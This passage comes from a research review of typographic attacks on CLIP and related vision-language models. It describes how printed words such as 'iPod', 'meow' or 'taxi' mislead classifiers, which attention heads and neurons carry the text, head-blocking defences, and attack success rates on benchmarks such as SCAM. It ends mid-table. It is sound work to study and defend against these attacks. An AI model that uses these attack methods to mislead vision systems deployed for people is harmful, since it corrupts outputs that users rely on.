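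The researchers looked for words that worked, so the success rates are not typical of all words. They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by examining neurons that seemed sensitive to text, and "shark" and "pizza" by trying short ImageNet class names. Most everyday photographs also contain fewer than eight copies of a word.

The rates in the table come from linear classifiers fitted to CLIP's image features, without the text encoder. These classifiers learned from photographs and had no class descriptions to compare with the printed word. If "shark" raises the score for great white sharks, the word must change the features in some of the same ways as a photograph of a shark. For some words, the classifier could instead have learned the link directly from printed text in the photographs. A few bins in ImageNet probably have "trash" printed on them, for example, though this explanation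 is less likely for "meow".

### Colour words in the wrong ink

People also find it hard to ignore a written word. In the Stroop test, they see the name of one colour printed in another, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. They respond more slowly and make more mistakes than when the word and ink match. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP the same task and found a very high error rate. They point out that CLIP, unlike people, can't take extra time over harder images.

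Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in more detail in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*. They drew ten colour words in each of ten inks, which gave 10 images where word and ink agreed and 90 where they conflicted. To test whether each model recognised the ink colour, they had it choose among ten descriptions such as "The text is written in red color". To test whether it read the word, they used descriptions such as "The text says RED".

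| Model | Correct word, conflicting images | Correct ink, conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 97.8% | 20.0% |
| SigLIP-2 | 100% | 5–6% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. SigLIP-2, a more recent model, also matches images with texts but uses a different loss. Both models named the ink color correctly whenever it matched the word, so misreading the question does not explain their errors. CLIP performed similarly on a larger set of 23,338 images with varied backgrounds and brightness, choosing the right word 99.5% of the time and the right ink color 15.9% of the time.

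The effect depends on whether CLIP can read the word. When Teker and colleagues replaced the colour names with scrambled strings such as "GRIV", CLIP chose the ink colour in about 78% of cases. Fainter letters also raised the share of answers that matched the ink colour, from 12% at high contrast to 32% at low contrast, and to 100% when the letters were the same colour as the background. Similarly, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), children who can't yet read show little Stroop interference, and it grows as reading becomes automatic.

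Teker and colleagues also looked for an explanation in CLIP's image vectors. They computed a vector for the contribution of each word and each ink colour. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors (6.36 compared with 2.99 on average), and the ink vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.79. The researchers then edited image vectors by subtracting one contribution and adding another. Swapping words made the image vector more similar to the new word's description every time, but swapping ink colours worked in only 37% of cases. They acknowledge that their method may miss some colour information if it is more widely distributed.

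Goh and colleagues found a neuron in CLIP that responds to the colour yellow and to the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". This is better evidence that CLIP connects written words with colours than the Stroop test, which CLIP could fail by matching words alone. When "red" appears in blue ink, only the wrong description, "The text is written in red color", contains the printed word, and CLIP could have learned to match the two because so many training captions repeat printed words.

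### Written words and social associations

Some multimodal neurons connect words with groups of people. One responds to images of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and also to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". Another responds to both immigration and Latin America. OpenAI also describes a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism.

To check whether the link between terrorism and Islam extended beyond one neuron, Goh and colleagues compared activations across the whole layer. They drew each word as an image, recorded the activations and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Apart from words containing "terror", the word most similar to "Terrorist" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52. Without subtracting the average, the similarity between "Terrorism" and "Muslim" is about 0.98, mostly because any two images of black text on a white background produce similar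 activations.

These associations suggest that a word on a sign or a T-shirt could change how CLIP labels a person in the same image, just as dollar signs can make it label a dog as a piggy bank. But apparently no one has published an experiment that adds words to pictures of people and measures the change in CLIP's social labels. We therefore don't know whether the effect occurs with ordinary photographs, or how large it is.

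*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) used artificial faces that differed in a single attribute, such as age, race or expression, to measure how CLIP's social judgments changed. Researchers could use the same design with a word added to each picture.

*Not Just Text* (2024) tested image generators that take a picture as input, and added words to that picture. It measured how well each generated image matched the added word, using the CLIP score multiplied by 100. Across four sets of results, adding "African" raised the score by 2.1 to 4.6 points, "Muslim" by 1.2 to 2.7, and the neutral word "hat" by 4.4 to 6.3. The words clearly affected the output, but the score is a poor measure of how the output changed. If any of the lettering remains in the generated image, CLIP can read it, and the score will rise even if the people in the picture look the same.

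### Do related words interfere more?

Multimodal neurons suggest that CLIP represents a written word and the thing it names in a similar way. Psychologists test for this in people with a task called *picture-word interference*. A participant names the category of a picture that has a word printed on it, and takes longer if the word belongs to a different category. The delay is longer when the word is related in meaning to the picture, so "dog" slows responses to a picture of a cat more than "car" does. The usual explanation is that words and pictures activate the same store of meanings, where related meanings compete.

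In *Language-biased image classification* (2022), Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues adapted this test for CLIP. They printed each of 150 words on each of 274 pictures, in red with a white border, which gave 41,100 images. Twelve of the words named broad categories, such as "animal", and 138 named specific ones, such as "dog". CLIP then classified each image using either the broad or the specific words as its classes. Since CLIP has no reaction time, the researchers counted how often adding a word to a picture changed its answer.

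| Printed word | Answer changed, broad classes | Answer changed, specific classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 92.8% | 41.2% |
| Specific | 28.3% | 74.0% |

The rates of changed answers are highest when the printed word is one of the possible answers. But many answers changed even when it was not, and some of the new answers were related to the word. So CLIP can connect a written word with a class that has a different name, though the rates include every changed answer, related or not.

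The wording of the descriptions could be part of the problem, because "a photo of a dog" also fits a photograph of the word "dog". Lemesle and colleagues tried descriptions that specified the picture, such as "a red word label over a picture of a dog". With specific words and classes, the rate fell only from 74.0% to 66.2%. Also quoting the word printed on the image lowered the rate to 34.9%, but this requires knowing the word in advance.

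To test whether printed words interfere more when they are closer in meaning to CLIP's original answer, Lemesle and colleagues measured that similarity with Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors based on the contexts in which they occur. The similarities were about the same whether or not the answer had changed. Similarity in spelling made no difference either, and the results held for six image encoders, including ResNets and vision transformers. Answers did change more often when CLIP's confidence on the original picture had been lower.

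Lemesle and colleagues conclude that CLIP's image encoder represents written words separately from pictures. Their result shows that CLIP's interference differs from people's, but this conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. A related word has less of a gap to close, but it may also support the original answer. Suppose a picture of a cat has a similarity of 0.27 to "cat", 0.23 to "dog" and 0.18 to "car", and a printed word adds 0.10 to the similarity for its own class. If words and pictures share meaning, "dog" will also raise the similarity to "cat", say by 0.05, while "car" will not:

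| Printed word | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to the printed word |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| "car" | 0.27 | 0.28 |

Both words win by the same margin. These numbers are invented so that the two effects cancel exactly, but they show that an encoder with shared meanings could produce the result Lemesle and colleagues found.

Lemesle and colleagues' second piece of evidence has a similar weakness. They compared the vectors of 156 pictures, first without words and then with the same word on every picture. Adding a word made all the vectors more alike, but the pattern of differences between categories stayed much the same, whether the word was "animal" or "person". They expected a shared representation to affect some categories more than others. But if a word adds roughly the same vector to every picture, it will make all the pictures' vectors more alike and preserve most of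 the pattern, even if the vector for "animal" resembles that of a photographed animal.

The attacks with "meow" and dollar signs test how the written text relates to the target class rather than to the original picture. Adding "meow" to pictures of all kinds of things made a classifier label them as Siamese cats, though it had learned that class from photographs. This is hard to explain unless the written word and the photographed cat share some features.

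The overlap is only partial, however. The image-based word vectors that Goh and colleagues made from drawings of words reflect both meaning and spelling. The nearest neighbours of "France" include "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". In *Dyslexify*, a classifier fitted to the final state of the class token identified the word written on an image with more than 99% accuracy, even though the image also showed an object from another class. If the model represented written and photographed things identically, this classifier could not distinguish the word from the object, except perhaps by signal strength.

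### Later work on neurons

Goh and colleagues studied ResNets, and it is less clear how far their findings apply to individual neurons in vision transformers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, examined the neurons in the small networks that follow the attention heads in each layer. These neurons have little direct effect on the image's vector and act mainly through the attention heads of later layers. Switching a neuron off also reveals little, because others can compensate. They therefore calculated each neuron's *second-order effect*, which is its contribution through the later heads alone.

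In a 12-layer model, the neurons with the largest effects were in layers 8 to 10, and each had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of ImageNet images. A single direction in the space that CLIP's images and texts share could describe most neurons, so the researchers could express each one as a combination of words. Many combined unrelated concepts, such as one associated with both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

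Such combinations can be used to mislead CLIP without any writing. Gandelsman and colleagues looked for concepts that shared neurons with the wrong class, then had an image generator add them to pictures of the right class. Choosing between "dog" and "deer", CLIP misclassified about 23 of 100 generated dog pictures, compared with fewer than one when the researchers chose the neurons at random. For ships and trucks, the figure was about six in 100. Typographic attacks may thus belong to a larger family of attacks, in which one thing activates a neuron that the model also uses to recognise another. Words are especially convenient for this because anyone can write one on a piece of paper.

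In *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, Bu and Gandelsman (2025) studied ResNet-based CLIP, the kind of model Goh and colleagues had studied. Its final attention layer combines information from different parts of the image. Bu and Gandelsman analysed each pairing of a neuron with a head of that layer and found that only a small share of the pairs contributed much to the output. Each pair corresponded roughly to one direction in the shared space. The same neuron can therefore have different effects through different heads, which a list of the images that activate it would not show.

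Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for mistakes that occur without an attacker. They trained a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks a vector down into a small number of components, each ideally representing one concept. Theirs had 30,000 components, with at most 64 active for any image. Some responded to watermarks, captions printed on pictures, or the character "O". The researchers then searched ImageNet photographs for cases where CLIP gave a high score to the wrong class and a component contributed far more than it did for images that really belonged to the class. They checked the candidates by hand and sorted them by cause:

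| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 |
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 |
| Text in the image | 21 |

Text accounts for 9% of these cases, so it also causes errors in ordinary photographs, though less often than ambiguous class names do. The counts cover pairs of a component and a class and don't show how many images each pair affects.

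Dreyer and colleagues also found that linear classifiers trained on the same image vectors were better than zero-shot classification at telling real members of a class from images that only contained misleading text. A likely reason is that a class description resembles both the object and its written name, whereas a classifier trained on photographs is less likely to give weight to features that only the written name activates.

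## Attention heads that carry written words to the output

In CLIP's vision transformers, a printed word can change the model's answer only if attention heads carry information about the word to the class token. Researchers have traced much of this transfer to fewer than one in ten heads, mainly in the second half of the network. It is less clear how much of the signal takes other routes.

### Splitting the image vector into contributions

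The heads and small networks each add to the class token's vector, so the finished image vector is a sum. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, separated this sum into its parts. Before CLIP rescales it to length 1, the image vector is

$$
v = e + \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{l,h,i} + \sum_{l} m_l
$$

Here *c*ₗ,ₕ,ᵢ is what head *h* in layer *l* copies from position *i* to the class token, *m*ₗ is the contribution of the small network in layer *l*, and *e* comes from the class token's starting vector. (The formula leaves out a normalisation step, which the researchers handled separately.)

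Each part of the image vector *v* lies in the space that CLIP's images and texts share, so one can compare it with a description. If *t* is the vector for "a photo of an iPod", the dot product of *v* and *t* is the sum of each part's dot product with *t*. When a head copies information from the patches that show a handwritten "iPod", the terms for that head and those patches can raise the score for "iPod".

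Gandelsman and colleagues tested which parts of the model matter by replacing their contributions with averages over ImageNet images, which removes any information about the individual picture. They used OpenCLIP models of several sizes, including ViT-B (Base), ViT-L (Large) and the larger ViT-H. Averaging the contributions of all the small networks lowered ViT-L's ImageNet accuracy only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Averaging all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy fell drastically when the last four were averaged too.

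The researchers then looked for the role of each head in those four layers, using an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's outputs for many images and a pool of 3,498 descriptions that ChatGPT wrote. It picks the description that accounts for the most variation in the outputs, removes that direction from both the outputs and the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Some heads in ViT-L turned out to have a clear theme:

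| Head | Theme | Two of its top descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | "A photo with the letter V", "A photo with the letter F" |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colours | "Sepia-toned photograph", "Image with a red color" |
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shapes | "An isosceles triangle", "An oval" |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | "Image with six subjects", "An image of the number 3" |

The counting head may respond both to how many things a picture shows and to written numerals, like a multimodal neuron.

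These themes can affect classification. On Waterbirds, replacing the outputs of the heads that specialise in locations with their average values raised ViT-L's worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 72.9%. Doing the same to ten randomly chosen heads gave at most 57.7% in five tries. The experiment tested backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether the letters head carries the words used in typographic attacks.

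Many heads had no clear theme. Bu and Gandelsman point out that CLIP has few heads compared with the number of concepts it learns, so each head has to encode several.

The decomposition could also miss heads that process written words, because it measures only what a head adds directly to the final vector, and an earlier head could act by changing what later layers receive. Most ImageNet photographs also contain little text, so a head that matters only for text could be replaced by its average output with almost no loss of accuracy. Finding such heads requires examining every layer with images that contain words.

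### When the printed label reaches the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues took a 100-class subset of ImageNet and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each image. They then used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of a vector's entries. They trained two probes on the class token's vector after each layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed label. They did this for five OpenCLIP models, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

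The accuracy of the object probe rose gradually from layer to layer. But in every model, the probe for the printed label did poorly in the early layers, then improved abruptly in the second half of the network.

Within a layer, the attention heads usually made both labels easier to predict, while the small network after them tended to make both harder to predict. To see why, the researchers counted how many independent directions they needed to describe 95% of the variation in ViT-B's class-token vectors. This number tended to rise after the attention heads and fall after the small network, especially in layers 3 to 7, which suggests that the heads add new information and the small networks compress or discard some of it.

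The probes show at which layer information about the word reaches the class token. The model could recognize the word earlier, since the patch vectors might already represent it several layers before. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

### Measuring which heads attend to text

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues measured how much of each head's attention goes to text. They added words at the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained very little text, so they knew which patches the words covered. The *typographic attention score* of head *h* in layer *l* is

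$$
T_{h,l} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{text}} a_i(x)}{\sum_{i} a_i(x)}
$$

where *a*ᵢ(*x*) is the weight the head gives to patch *i* when it updates the class token for image *x*. The upper sum covers only the patches with text, and the lower one covers all patches but leaves out the weight that the class token gives to itself. Dividing the score by the number of images gives the average share of patch attention that falls on the text. The words occupied the two bottom rows of patches. In a grid of 14 rows, a head that spread its attention evenly would therefore have a share of 14% and a score of about 1,430.

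Most heads in ViT-B showed no preference for the text. A few, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The probe for the printed label began to improve sharply only after the layers that contained these heads.

Because the words were always at the bottom, a head that favours the bottom of any picture would also score highly. Hufe and colleagues have better evidence for the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 in layer 6 (layers are numbered from 0 to 11). This head gave more total attention to the patches on the images with words in random places than on the originals. The originals fell into two groups by patch attention, and those in the high-attention group contained watermarks or copyright notices. The head therefore seems to respond to text wherever it appears.

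A head may score high without contributing to the attack, so the researchers went through the heads from the highest score down and tested the effect of blocking what each one adds to the class token. They kept a head in the set if blocking it improved object recognition on images with misleading words. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had dropped by one percentage point or too many heads in a row had failed this test. They call the resulting set a *circuit*, a term for a group of components that together produce a behaviour.

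| Model | Heads in the circuit | All heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 144 | 5.6% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 384 | 7.6% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 512 | 4.7% |
| ViT-g | 29 | 640 | 4.5% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 768 | 3.4% |

*Dyslexify* reports switching off up to 10.1% of a model's attention heads, but it appears to assume 12 heads per layer in every model. All the models except the smallest have 16, so the table uses corrected totals. Switching off these few heads raised accuracy on the test images with printed labels by up to 22 percentage points.

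### Shifting attention away from the patches

A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so its attention must go somewhere even when there is nothing to copy. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the heads in the circuit direct this attention to the class token. When an image contains no text, most of their attention goes to the class token, and when text is present, more of it goes to the patches.

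The researchers used this to control the heads directly. They set the weight on the class token to a chosen value *α* and rescaled the weights on the patches to fill the remainder:

$$
a'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_i = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}
$$

Suppose a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the class token, 0.3 to a patch with text and 0.1 to another patch. With *α* = 0.8, the two patches receive 0.15 and 0.05. With *α* = 0, they receive 0.75 and 0.25. The ratio between the patches stays the same, and only the total amount the head copies from them changes.

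Increasing *α* made the model less likely to answer with the printed label, while decreasing it strengthened the attack. (The figure caption for this result gives the opposite direction, but the formula and the text both support the one described here.) The experiment therefore shows that the heads in the circuit carry the printed word from the patches to the class token.

Part of the result follows from how the researchers chose the heads, since they kept only those whose removal helped against the attack. But that selection did not guarantee that the attack would become stronger when the heads paid more attention to the patches.

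### A dictionary for each head

The typographic attention score measures where a head's attention goes, without examining what the head copies. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, tried to measure both. They trained a sparse dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, for each attention layer in the last fifth of the network. It breaks the output of each head into components and uses all of them together to predict what the whole layer adds:

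$$
z_h = \sigma(W_h x_h + b_h), \qquad \hat{o} = D\,[z_1, \dots, z_H] + d
$$

Here *x*ₕ is the output of head *h*, *W*ₕ and *b*ₕ are the weights of that head's own encoder, and *σ* keeps the 128 strongest components in the layer and sets the rest to zero. The matrix *D* and the vector *d* turn the components *z* into a prediction *ô* of the layer's output.

The separate encoders ensure that each component belongs to one head. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a dictionary of the same size on all the heads at once. Its predictions were more accurate, but its components mixed the heads almost at random. The head that contributed most to a component typically accounted for only 10 to 14% of it.

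They then used two scores to decide whether a component responds to objects or to lettering. The *Clarity Score*, which other researchers had developed to judge how focused a component is, measures how similar the images that activate it are. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the CLIP vectors of these images, rescaled to length 1, the score is their average pairwise cosine similarity:

$$
\text{Clarity} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} u_i\cdot u_j
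$$

A component for Siamese cats scores highly because its images all show similar animals, while one for lettering scores low because it responds to product labels, book covers and watermarks on otherwise unrelated pictures.

The *Text Attribution Score* measures whether a component's activation depends on patches with text. Liu and colleagues shrank each picture slightly and printed a word in the strip this left along one side. For each patch *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the attention that the class token gives it and *g*ᵢ the amount of the component that its content would supply. The head's total for the component is *b* = Σ *a*ᵢ*g*ᵢ, and the effect of slightly increasing the attention score of patch *i* is

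$$
r_i = a_i\,(g_i - b)
$$

This value is large only if the head attends to the patch and the patch supplies more of the component than the average. A patch that receives a lot of attention but contributes nothing relevant does not count. The researchers set negative values to zero, averaged the rest over the patches with text (*R*_text) and over the other patches (*R*_other), and normalised the result:

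$$
\text{Text Attribution} = \frac{R_{\text{text}}}{R_{\text{text}} + R_{\text{other}}}
$$

A Text Attribution Score near 1 means the component depends mainly on text, and a score near 0 means it depends mainly on the rest of the picture. One component of head 7 in layer 10 of ViT-B had a Text Attribution Score of 0.92 and a Clarity Score of 0.23. In the same layer, a component of head 4 that responds to objects had scores of 0.07 and 0.70.

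Liu and colleagues scored each head by averaging the scores of its components. In the last fifth of the layers, heads with high Text Attribution Scores tended to have low Clarity Scores. This correlation was negative in all 29 layers they examined there, across five models, but fluctuated around zero in earlier layers. A single layer has too few heads to establish the pattern, and layers of the same model are not independent, but such consistency is unlikely to be chance. The agreement between the scores is useful because one is based on which images activate a component and the other on which patches do.

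As a further check, the researchers blocked one head at a time and measured how much object recognition improved on images with added words. They ranked the heads by this improvement and compared the result with the rankings from the two scores, using a rank correlation in which 1 means identical order.

| Ranking | ViT-B | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| Text Attribution Score | 0.57 | 0.35 |
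| Text attribution without a dictionary | 0.65 | 0.40 |

The scores are a fair guide in the small model and a rough one in the larger model. The method in the third row uses the same kind of attribution without a dictionary and does at least as well as the Text Attribution Score, so the dictionary isn't needed for that purpose. The same group's earlier method, described by Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, also works without a dictionary. It calculates the attribution for random directions in each head's output. They argue that random directions are more likely to pick up a meaningful concept in a single head's output than in the much larger vector that all the heads share.

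The dictionary matters for the Clarity Score. With the shared dictionary, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.49 in ViT-B and from 0.40 to 0.12 in ViT-H.

Blocking groups of heads gave clearer results. Blocking the heads with low Clarity Scores raised accuracy on images with added words by 13 to 23 percentage points, depending on the model. Blocking each of twenty random groups of the same size changed accuracy by an average of −5 to +8 points. In ViT-bigG, however, the best random group came within 0.2 points of the low-scoring group.

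### What the two scores detect

Neither score shows that a head responds to a word's meaning. When Liu and colleagues replaced the printed words with scrambled characters, the Text Attribution Score ranked the heads in a similar order (correlation 0.98 in ViT-B and 0.79 in ViT-H). The score therefore picks out heads that respond to the shapes of lettering, whether or not the letters form a word. In ViT-B, even a blank strip along the edge gave a useful ranking, so some of the heads the score selects may just attend to borders, but in ViT-H, strips without lettering gave a poor ranking.

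The Clarity Score has a different weakness because it measures the similarity of images with CLIP. CLIP responds to written words, so it gives similar vectors to unrelated pictures that carry the same word. If a component responds to that word, its images look like a coherent group and its score rises. When the researchers printed words from a list of five on the test images, the score's correlation with the effect of blocking each head fell from 0.61 to 0.17 in ViT-B and from 0.28 to zero in ViT-H. When they measured the similarity of the same images with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, the correlations were 0.59 and 0.28. A Clarity Score is therefore more reliable on varied photographs than on a collection where the same words recur.

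### Evidence from earlier layers

The heads described so far bring a word to the class token, but some processing of the word must happen before that. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) studied both components and the connections between them. They tested the connections in a ViT-B model one by one, using pairs of images with and without an added word. For each connection, they replaced the signal from the image with the word with the signal from the image without it. If this hardly changed the model's score for the printed class, they removed the connection from the circuit.

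They then took the average difference between images with and without the word, and subtracted it from the outputs that feed the remaining connections to weaken the attack. For large lettering, this reduced the attack's success rate from 39.1% to 2.8%. Intervening only in the early layers was enough to lower the success rate, but intervening on random sets of connections of the same size was not.

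Żukowska and colleagues conclude that information about the text follows identifiable paths in the early layers. This is compatible with the late jump in the probe results, because the probes examined only the class token, while this method also changes the patch vectors. But CLIP may not have recognised the word that early. Everything in the picture passes through the early layers, so subtracting the difference there could work by erasing the strokes of the letters before later layers combine them into a word.

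In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a ViT-B model and report that unwanted features are easiest to separate in the middle layers. But they compared layers on hair colour and backgrounds, so the finding may not hold for written words. On the celebrity portraits, switching off components for blond hair raised worst-group accuracy most in layers 7 and 8, from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, layer 2 was best, with a rise from 22.4% to 24.6%. With a looser rule for choosing components, the best layers were 9 for the portraits and 5 for Waterbirds.

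Joseph and colleagues studied typographic attacks only in the last layer. They found 495 components associated with text, about 1% of the total, and switching these off made the model more robust. Their results show that text remains partly separable from other information at the end of the network, but they don't show where CLIP reads it. Another of their measurements fits the probes in *Dyslexify*. The number of components active in the class token was low in the early layers and increased around layers 6 and 7, where the highest-scoring typographic head in ViT-B is also located.

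### Other routes for the signal

Blocking a small set of heads removes much of a printed word's influence, so these heads must carry much of the signal. But an attack can fail even if part of the signal gets through, because it fails whenever the class named by the printed word scores lower than the object's class.

Models with blocked heads can still read, but less accurately. Hufe and colleagues tested their models on photographs of single words, with a short list of possible answers for each. Blocking the heads lowered ViT-bigG's accuracy from 74.8% to 54.5% and ViT-B's from 55.5% to 25.0%. Some of the remaining ability could come from heads that the search left out to protect accuracy on ordinary images.

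The two groups also found useful heads in different places. Liu and colleagues blocked heads only in the last fifth of the network, which in ViT-B means the last two layers. This excluded the head in layer 6 that had the highest typographic attention score, yet blocking the heads they selected protected ViT-B about as well as the circuit from *Dyslexify* did. The middle heads may pass information about the word to the late ones, or both may contribute separately. Blocking each set of heads alone, then both together, and measuring how much of the printed word's similarity remains would help distinguish these possibilities.

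Individual heads also vary in which words they respond to. In a picture of a boar with a neon sign reading "cauliflower", the attribution for head 7 in layer 10 of ViT-B covered the word, while that for head 11 in layer 11 covered only part of it. In a picture of a melon with a note reading "pot", the attribution for head 11 highlighted the word, while that for head 7 missed it. Two pictures are not much evidence, but if different heads respond to different words, a selection based on one set of words could miss heads that matter for others.

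Ordinary CLIP classification uses only the class token, but many large vision-language models receive the patch vectors as well or instead. The method in *Dyslexify* stops heads from writing to the class token but leaves the patches unchanged, so the text can still reach the language model through them. Liu and colleagues therefore switched off the selected heads at every position when they tested such models. This improved Gemma 3's and Qwen3-VL's answers about images with misleading words, but had almost no effect on InternVL3.5's. In InternVL3.5, two separately trained dictionaries also selected largely different heads in the deepest layer, so its encoder may not concentrate reading in a few late heads.

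## How strongly written words change the answers of CLIP and systems built on it

The apple labelled "iPod" showed that a written word can override an object in CLIP's answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers have photographed everyday objects with misleading words on or beside them. Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), Ilharco and colleagues (2022; the PAINT set) and Azuma and Matsui (2023; the RTA-100 set) did so to test ways of making CLIP ignore words. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2026) built the largest set, in *SCAM*.

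| Set | Photographs | Kinds of object | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materzyńska and colleagues | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| PAINT | 110 | 89 | 87 |
| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

### The SCAM photographs

Nine people took the SCAM photographs with different phones, in homes, shops and streets. Each picture shows an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten English word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". Some of the words matter in traffic, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn".

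The researchers then made two more versions of every photograph. NoSCAM covers the word with a patch of the note's colour. SynthSCAM shows the same word on the note in a standard computer font, in the original ink colour. All three versions include the note, so differences in accuracy between them can't be due to the note hiding part of the scene.

Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 models, including CLIP models from several groups and the related SigLIP models. Each model chose between only two labels, the object and the word written in the image, so a score below 50% means that it chose the written word more often than the object. The researchers put each label into 32 templates, such as "a photo of a clean clock", averaged the text vectors for each label and took the label whose average was more similar to the image.

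With only two labels, the test is easy when the written word is hidden, because the wrong label has nothing to do with the picture. Most models then score above 97%. But having two labels also favours the attack, because the written word is always one of them. A clock with "taxi" written on it would be misclassified less often if the user's list of labels left out "taxi", though the word could still shift the answer towards "car" or "bus".

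### Results for 99 models

Accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on average with handwritten words and by 36 with digital ones, though the drop varied widely between models. In the table, the number after the slash is the width of a patch in pixels.

| Model | Training data | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Digital word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | OpenAI | 97.8% | 36.6% | 22.4% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI | 99.1% | 40.1% | 26.6% |
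| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.4% | 70.9% | 58.9% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | WebLI (Google) | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |

The average understates the effect on models that people are likely to use. The preprint *SCAM* (2025) lists every model in its appendix, and 13 of them were trained on DataComp's small and medium pools. These models are poor classifiers, and the handwritten words changed their accuracy by less than two points. Without these 13 models, the average fall would be about 30 points.

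The older sets of photographs give similar results. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 40.0% on PAINT and 36.9% on RTA-100, close to its 40.1% on SCAM.

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital words are a reliable substitute for handwritten ones, which would save researchers from taking new photographs. Their data support this for identifying which pictures are vulnerable. Among the models that scored above 90% with the word hidden, handwritten and digital words had the same outcome in about 85% of cases, and when the handwritten word misled the model, the digital one almost always did too. But digital words overstate the size of the effect by ten points on average, probably because a clean font is easier to read than handwriting.

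The design of the image encoder also affects accuracy. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% with handwritten words, while its ResNets averaged 35.8%. Among models trained on the same captions, two SigLIP models averaged 75.8% and two CLIP models averaged 69.0%. The number of parameters showed no clear relation to accuracy.

### Training data and the amount of training

To study the effect of training data, Westerhoff and colleagues compared models that all used the ViT-B/16 architecture. Several had learned from the same DataComp pool of web pairs, filtered in different ways:

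| Filter | Accuracy with handwritten words |
|---|---|
| Captions that overlap with ImageNet's classes | 91.8% |
| Images that resemble ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| None | 88.7% |
| High CLIP score | 71.2% |

The CLIP scores came from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is itself easily misled by written words in images. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that models trained on the filtered data pick up the same weakness. This would fit the loop in which CLIP selects captions that repeat printed words and the next model learns from those captions.

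Alternatively, the model may learn everything better, including how to read, because a CLIP filter also removes captions unrelated to their images. The preprint's full list shows how accuracy changes as the amount of training grows. Each cell gives accuracy with the word hidden, then with the handwritten word.

| Pairs seen in training | Architecture | No filter | CLIP-score filter |
|---|---|---|---|
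| 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7% → 74.3% | 76.3% → 76.6% |
| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1% → 89.8% | 91.3% → 90.7% |
| 1.28 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0% → 88.7% | 98.5% → 71.2% |
| 12.8 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5% → 74.7% | 99.5% → 57.6% |

The notes had almost no effect on the models with the least training, presumably because these models can't read small words in a scene. With more training, the models became better at recognising objects but much easier to mislead. The architecture changes from row to row, so some of the trend could come from larger networks or smaller patches. But the trend also appears when the architecture stays the same. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp's own selection scored 80.1% after 1.28 billion pairs and 68.4% after about ten times as many pairs drawn from a larger pool.

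A high score on SCAM can therefore mean that a model recognises the object despite the word, or that it didn't read the word, which matters when comparing filters. At the two larger scales, the CLIP filter lowered accuracy with handwritten words by about 17 points but barely changed accuracy with the words hidden. Accuracy with the words hidden was too close to 100% to show whether the filtered models were better at recognising objects, and SCAM doesn't measure how well each model reads the notes.

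### Reading a word and being overruled by it

If models that read better were always easier to mislead, the models trained on LAION should be the worst affected. Lin and colleagues drew words on blank backgrounds and found that a LAION-2B model gave them a higher similarity to their written form than OpenAI's model did. On the SCAM photographs, the LAION models nonetheless do better:

| Training data | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
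|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
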